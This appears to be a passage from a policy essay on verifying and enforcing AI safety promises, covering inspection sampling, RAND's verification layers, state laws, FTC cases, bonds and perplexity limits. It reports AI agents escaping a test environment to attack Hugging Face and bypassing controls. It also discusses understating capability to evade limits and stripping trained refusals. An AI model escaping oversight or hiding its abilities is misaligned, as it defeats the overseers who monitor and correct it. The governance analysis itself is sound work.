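Rarer breaches take more checks to detect. If a breach affects a fraction *f* of records, a 95% chance of detecting it takes roughly 3/*f* checks. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which presents a design for monitoring data centres, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator that misreports one record in a thousand.

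All these figures assume that inspectors recognise a breach when they see one. If the purpose of a request is so unclear that they recognise only one breach in five, 300 checks have a 45% chance of detecting a breach instead of 95%, and inspectors need about 1,500 checks to get back to 95%. If they can never recognise a breach, no number of checks will help.

Random checks can detect a breach that goes on for months, such as surveillance, but they are nearly useless against a single catastrophic request. If there is one such request among a million, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and they would probably find it too late. A supplier worried about such requests has to screen every request automatically and accept false alarms.

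### How much, and how soon

Nuclear inspectors have a clearer idea of what they need to catch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency's timeliness goal is to detect that a significant quantity is missing within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is nearly ready to use, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon.

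Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want AI inspections to give "early and reliable" warning, meaning before the cheat gains any meaningful advantage. Nobody has agreed on how early or how reliable the warning must be for AI, but a contract could set figures. For example, it could require inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting within a month that a model has helped track more than 1,000 Americans. Inspectors could then work out how many requests to check. None of the clauses OpenAI has published sets such a figure.

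### Six ways to check on a rival

Companies and governments may also want to check what their rivals are doing. When an interviewer asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Cankaya and colleagues cite this as a reason to develop ways of checking.

The most detailed plan comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws partly on interviews with 18 experts. Inspectors must check that a state's declared AI work matches its description and follows the rules, and that the state has no undeclared AI work, whether in known data centres or secret ones. The paper proposes six layers of verification, any one of which could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

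| Layer | What it could establish | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip ran, in the most detail | Basic versions are on sale, but not ones fit to police a treaty |
| Network taps, which record data passing between chips | Whether that data matches the declared work | Prototypes |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Parts in development, with unsolved technical problems |
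| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever staff know, including about secret sites | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | The same, partly through inconsistent answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence agencies | Secret sites, purchases and plans | Already at work |

Several weak layers can add up to a strong system. If each of the six layers independently had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. But the last three all depend partly on people being willing and able to talk, so a government that frightened its engineers into silence could defeat all three. If those three always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance of detection would drop to 87%, and without the three technical layers it would be 40%.

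The technical layers of verification will take years to build. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Inspectors could visit data centres now, but a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies started today, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to put a meter in every chip.

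Software can already identify AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests that Ansari cites. But the operators in such tests aren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well the method works against operators who are.

### Why Baker thinks it can be done

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, checking compliance with a treaty on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. States might not want to reveal where their data centres are, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. Inspections cost money and interrupt work, but Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost at or below what states accept for nuclear inspections. States also lack the legal powers and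 habits that inspections require, but nuclear inspections started small, with research reactors, and expanded later.

The nuclear record is encouraging. Baker looked at the strongest widely used system for each of three tasks: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and detecting nuclear tests. None has had a known major failure, though some failures may never have been discovered. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA's inspectors used to concentrate on sites that governments had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb elsewhere. States strengthened the inspections only after that.

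Baker's conclusion holds only if there is a way to inspect chips that protects secrets at an acceptable price, and a limited inspection system that states can expand quickly once they want to. It compares how difficult the problems are, not how much governments care about solving them. Baker acknowledges that states will probably put up with less trouble for AI than they did for nuclear weapons.

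#### Better algorithms

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, but the computing needed to build a capable model keeps falling as algorithms improve. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for extra duties at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Ansari notes that the computing behind leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, leading models two years from now will use sixteen times as much computing as a threshold set at today's level. Meanwhile, developers may learn to build today's most dangerous models with computing below the threshold. The treaty would then burden many harmless projects and miss some dangerous ones, unless its members kept revising it.

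Developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites. Start-ups have done this with models of up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which classifies ways of tracking AI chips, leaves open whether someone could use ordinary consumer chips to break an agreement.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a US–Chinese agreement that would restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training. The research restrictions could slow how quickly algorithms improve, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can monitor research.

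#### Secrets

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between monitoring and secrecy with a device on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes a hash, a short code derived from all the data that passes through. If anyone changes the data later, its hash will no longer match, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.

The company keeps the data and gives the inspector only the codes. Later the inspector picks some codes at random, and the company must send the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust. Computers there check that the data fits the codes, rerun the work and report whether the work was what the company declared. The inspector never sees the model or the customers' messages. The facility resembles the trusted third party that Coe and Vaynman recommend, except that it consists mostly of machines.

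Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device wouldn't find secret data centres, and somebody would still have to decide which uses to allow.

#### Limits on use

Most of these proposals cover training. Baker and colleagues address work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out nearly everything a single customer does with a finished model. A military unit could use a tiny fraction of that computing power to search phone records for protesters.

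Some of the proposals could help a little. Inspectors might confirm that a data centre is running a particular model that has passed its safety tests, or that it is only answering requests and not training anything new, but they would still have to find out what the answers were used for.

### Tests and talks in 2026

Engineers have begun to build some of the equipment needed to detect a breach. The hardware company Amodo describes its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps with a system that reruns samples of the work to see if the results match. A start-up called Lucid Computing has fitted similar equipment to servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings even when they are bad. The field most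 needs this kind of test, but Amodo reports no results from either project yet, and a few racks are far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

Interest has grown among the people who would be inspected. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for incidents. One government can use such a channel to ask the other what happened, but cannot use it to check the answer.

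Researchers from the United States and China have started working on how to detect a breach. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, late November 2026) sorts the methods into oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure. According to the paper, some methods are more mature than others, and more research and testing are needed to find arrangements both countries will accept.

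### Whistleblowers and leaks

A person who works on a forbidden project often knows its purpose, which a monitor reading prompts may miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use. They have in mind confidential reports to an inspector on a narrow list of subjects, so that an engineer could report a violation without giving military secrets to the press.

Money can encourage people to report wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues give the example of three people who revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle the case, and the three received $83 million.

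The inspection formula also applies to people. If 300 people know about a breach and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one will do so is 95%. But people in the same organisation face the same threats and hear the same justifications, so their decisions aren't independent. If 10,000 people were working on the Soviet germ programme at any one time, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of telling the West in a given year, the formula would give the West a 63% chance of hearing from someone in the first year. The West waited more than fifteen years for Pasechnik. Few of these people could travel, many knew only their own part of the work, and the penalty for talking was severe.

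Leaks have worked better in the United States, though slowly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists documents proving that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. A newspaper had reported much of this in 2006, but the government wouldn't confirm it. A secret court had approved the collection, so officials could say it was lawful. In 2015 an appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it, and Congress ended the collection that year.

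AI may make whistleblowers rarer, because it can do work that once took a large staff. If a surveillance programme needs 30 analysts instead of 300, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that anyone does falls from 95% to 26%.

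## Laws and other devices that give promises force

An engineer who reports a broken safety promise may lose their job for it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI companies from punishing some of the people who speak up. It also makes the largest companies legally answerable for promises they used to make voluntarily.

### Statutes that hold companies to their own plans

The main duties in SB 53 fall on developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, or the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not seriously mislead the public about how they manage catastrophic risk.

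The company still writes the framework and can rewrite it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So the law enforces whatever the company currently promises. If the framework says the company "may consider" a pause, the company can carry on without breaking that promise.

*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, describes the law's approach as "trust, but verify". The law relies more on trust than on verification, because it doesn't require companies to hire an outside auditor. Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits every year from 2028. Yearly audits work well for lasting breaches, such as a company quietly dropping a test it promised to run. But if a breach starts on a random day, the next audit is six months away on average, which is far too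 late for a single catastrophic release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Regulating the Frontier*, a report from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes all three state laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Laws of this kind mostly let companies decide how much risk to accept.

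A fine of $1 million is tiny for the companies these laws cover. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in more than $400 billion in 2025.

| Company's annual revenue | Time it takes to bring in $1 million | 3% of its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 17.5 hours | $15 million |
| $10 billion | 53 minutes | $300 million |
| $400 billion | 79 seconds | $12 billion |

Under the AI Act, the European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The power to fine them began only in August 2026, so there is little record of how the EU has used it.

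Suppose a company earns $5 billion a year from one model, and its framework requires another week of testing before it releases the next, which would earn as much again. Skipping the week would bring in about $96 million. A certain fine of $1 million would hardly affect that decision. A European fine of $150 million would deter the company if it expected regulators to catch it and impose the full amount about two times in three. (A company might also lose customers over either fine, or face several penalties at once.)

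Companies also have some influence over the laws that bind them. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments also narrowed the group of whistleblowers SB 53 protects, mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks. A programmer on another team who discovers a breach must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

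The federal government may override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

These statutes hardly regulate what governments do with AI. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the EU's AI Act exempts military and national security uses.

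### When a public promise becomes a deception case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that deceives the public, even if no law required the company to say anything. It has to show that a statement would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. So if a company advertises that it monitors its models constantly and knows that it doesn't, the FTC can base a case on that claim.

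The FTC enforced many privacy promises in this way. It accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it, and in 2012 it ordered the company to stop. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek penalties for breaking an order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order. That is a serious penalty even for a company of its size, although it came seven years after the order.

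Safety promises are harder to enforce than privacy promises. A broken promise is deceptive only if it misled people while it was in force, so a company that openly withdraws a promise before acting differently usually avoids liability for deception. In one exception, the FTC acted in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which had promised customers not to share their data without consent, rented it out anyway and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The customers had already handed over their data under the old promise. People who might die in an AI catastrophe usually haven't handed over anything under a safety promise, and many have never read it.

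In late September 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating both companies, amid scrutiny of AI security incidents they had not disclosed. The FTC issued formal demands for documents in October, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand runs to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The commission wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, and it plans to make executives testify. The request for marketing materials fits a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew.

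The inquiry hasn't yet shown that either company deceived anyone. There is also reason to doubt that the commission would treat Anthropic impartially, since Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in 2025 and his administration spent much of 2026 fighting the company in court. The power to enforce safety promises also lets an agency use an investigation to punish a company the government dislikes.

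California sued OpenAI after about 700 AI agents running on the company's experimental models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that the company missed or ignored earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed their controls and says it is strengthening those controls. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

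Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to the state's investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed 27. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. Even officials who can issue subpoenas may have trouble finding out whether an AI company has kept its word.

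California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $400,000. But courts can count misleading statements instead, as a California trial judge did in a case against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in that case. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and to order that they stop. The order may matter most, because a company that disobeys it would be in contempt of court.

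Deception law may also lead companies to promise less. A precise statement, such as "we review every alert within an hour", is easy to prove false. A company that wants to avoid lawsuits will therefore prefer a statement like "we take safety seriously", which is nearly impossible to disprove, unless a statute like SB 53 requires it to publish something definite.

### Limits on what the government may do

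The Pentagon can persuade a supplier to delete a limit from a contract, but only Congress can repeal a statute, and Congress also controls the Pentagon's budget.

Amodei worried that the law lets agencies buy Americans' data without a warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required agencies to get a court order for much of that data. The Senate never voted on it.

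Congress passes a defence bill every year, so supporters of a limit on military AI have a regular chance to add one. The bill that became law in December 2024 addressed the most extreme case, nuclear weapons, by declaring that AI "should not" compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision to use them. This is a statement of policy with no penalty. Congress was still working on the latest defence bill in early December 2026.

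A ban would also need somebody to enforce it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists challenged a surveillance law because they thought the government was probably intercepting their calls. The Supreme Court dismissed the case 5–4 because the challengers couldn't show that it was. Secrecy therefore shields surveillance from lawsuits. Congress could partly address this by requiring an inspector general to check samples of AI use and report to congressional committees.

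A treaty could bind several governments at once. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a slower route to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules too.

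Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a human's approval and one that doesn't can be the same aircraft with different software. An army could comply for years, then remove the approval step on the first day of a war. The Soviet Union similarly prepared for nuclear tests while its promise not to test was still in force.

### Liability, insurance and bonds

Liability law generally lets people sue a company whose carelessness injured them, even if they have no contract with it. A cyberattack victim may therefore have a claim against an AI developer that never promised them anything. But a company can't pay more than it owns, as Shavell's work on judgment-proof defendants showed. Military suppliers have further protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government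 approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor warned it of the dangers it knew about.

Compulsory insurance gives private insurers a reason to look for danger. They can demand inspections, charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it, and a developer that must have insurance can't ignore a refusal.

Owners of American nuclear reactors have shared the cost of major accidents for decades. Each plant must carry $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a pool of about $16 billion. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up a body that inspects its members' plants and whose ratings can affect their insurance premiums. AI developers in a similar pool would have a reason to check on one another, because each would pay for the others' mistakes, although they would worry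 about revealing secrets to rivals.

Insurers know roughly how often reactors fail, but they have few AI accidents from which to estimate how often those will happen. Some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary liability policies. The pool would also cover only a small part of the worst losses, such as about 1/600 of a $10 trillion loss.

A company can back its promise with a bond, which is money it hands over in advance and loses if an independent judge finds a breach. Suppose the company could gain $1 billion by breaking its promise, and the judge would catch it half the time. A $5 billion bond makes the expected penalty $2.5 billion, more than the company would gain, so the promise is credible. Because somebody else already holds the money, the company can't escape the penalty by going bankrupt, and nobody has to find the courage to punish an important customer.

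The company and its customer must not be able to cancel the bond between themselves, as Schelling's house buyer could cancel his bet if the other party to it agreed. A civil liberties group could hold a veto over any change, but it shouldn't also receive the forfeited money, or it would have a reason to find breaches where there were none. The bond must also be real money rather than just the company's promise to pay. American coal-mining companies have to guarantee that they will restore the land they dig up, but some states let large companies back this guarantee with only their own finances, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016.

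A government is unlikely to post a bond that it would forfeit for breaking a promise, and if it did, it might pass a law to get the money back. The threat of losing a bond also wouldn't restrain a company that expected breaking its promise to give it a decisive lead over everyone else.

### Company structures that resist pressure

A company can give power over its promises to people who wouldn't profit from breaking them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. This could make it harder for investors to install a board that would drop a costly limit. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

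OpenAI's experience shows how weak formal power can be. Its nonprofit board, which had a duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Many of the employees owned a stake in OpenAI and would have lost a lot of money if it had collapsed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Engineers may threaten to quit to defend a safety promise, as at Google in 2018, but OpenAI's employees used that threat against the board whose job was to restrain the company.

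Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are now both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. This means investors can't easily sue a board for turning down money for the sake of safety, but it does less to force a reluctant board to turn that money down. Delaware law, which governs most such companies, allows shareholders with a substantial stake, but not members of the public, to sue over how directors strike the balance.

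### Refusals trained into the model

A developer can also train a model to refuse forbidden uses. That training still applies on a classified network, where the developer can't see how the model is used. A refusal comes before the harm, so it doesn't depend on an inspector or a court. If the customer has a fixed copy of the model, the developer can't loosen its refusals until the customer installs a new version.

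Trained refusals stopped many, but not all, of the Yemeni rocket team's requests. They are less useful against surveillance. Because a prompt often doesn't reveal its purpose, the model would have to refuse a lot of legitimate police work or let most surveillance through.

Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals. The California Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while it experiments with models. A government could insist on a version that rarely refuses, as the Pentagon wanted, and a customer that holds the parameters can retrain the model itself. A trained refusal is therefore a commitment only to the extent that something else stops the developer and the customer from changing it. For instance, they could agree that neither may retrain the model without an inspector general's consent.

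A developer that can train a model to refuse surveillance could also secretly train it to refuse other things or to serve the developer's interests, which gives customers a reason to be wary. The D.C. Circuit worried about something similar when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Developers could reduce that fear by publishing what they train their models to refuse and letting customers test for anything else.

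### Limits that rivals agree on together

Anthropic stopped promising to hold back alone because careless rivals might overtake it. A promise that takes effect only if rivals make it too would remove much of that fear, since the companies would slow down together.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for them in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

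Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. As a model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ be the probabilities it gave to the pieces that really came next. Its loss is

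−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gave the correct piece a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69 and its perplexity 2, as though it were guessing between two equally likely pieces each time. A lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's private code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when the company's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. In terms of perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.1.

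A limit on computing power goes out of date as developers learn to do more with less. A limit on perplexity would account for better algorithms, because they lower a model's perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for such a measure. He also thanks OpenAI for publishing its scores even though this hurts the company by showing competitors where it stands. Publication is therefore a costly signal, though OpenAI would give up far more by stopping development.

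Four days after the proposal, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good answers, and it learns to solve scientific problems and write code. By Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path.

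Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave untouched. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so two years under it would yield roughly one year's usual gains. Ivanov isn't sure it does, because companies that couldn't improve the first stage would put more effort into the second.

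Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. A company near a limit on perplexity would want its model to look worse than it is, and hiding ability is much easier than faking it. The company could test the model on unusually difficult code, or stop the first stage of training early and finish it in the second. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their scores can't be compared. A common test run by outsiders would help with this, and Kaplan favours placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

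Constantin points out that the OpenAI proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Without those details, it resembles the nuclear test moratorium of 1958, which lasted as long as each side preferred it to testing. OpenAI does have some evidence of good faith. After an agent escaped, the company says, it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time in September, "at a real competitive cost".

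In *Our principles*, OpenAI likewise expects periods when it will have to work with governments and rivals to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". It also says it may change its principles, and promises only to be open about when and why. An agreement among rivals could take that freedom away, but only if the companies gave someone else the power to block such changes. They would also have to bring in the Chinese developers of open-weight models, who by Raschka's estimate were only about three months behind. Otherwise, companies that paused at the limit for a year could lose their entire lead.
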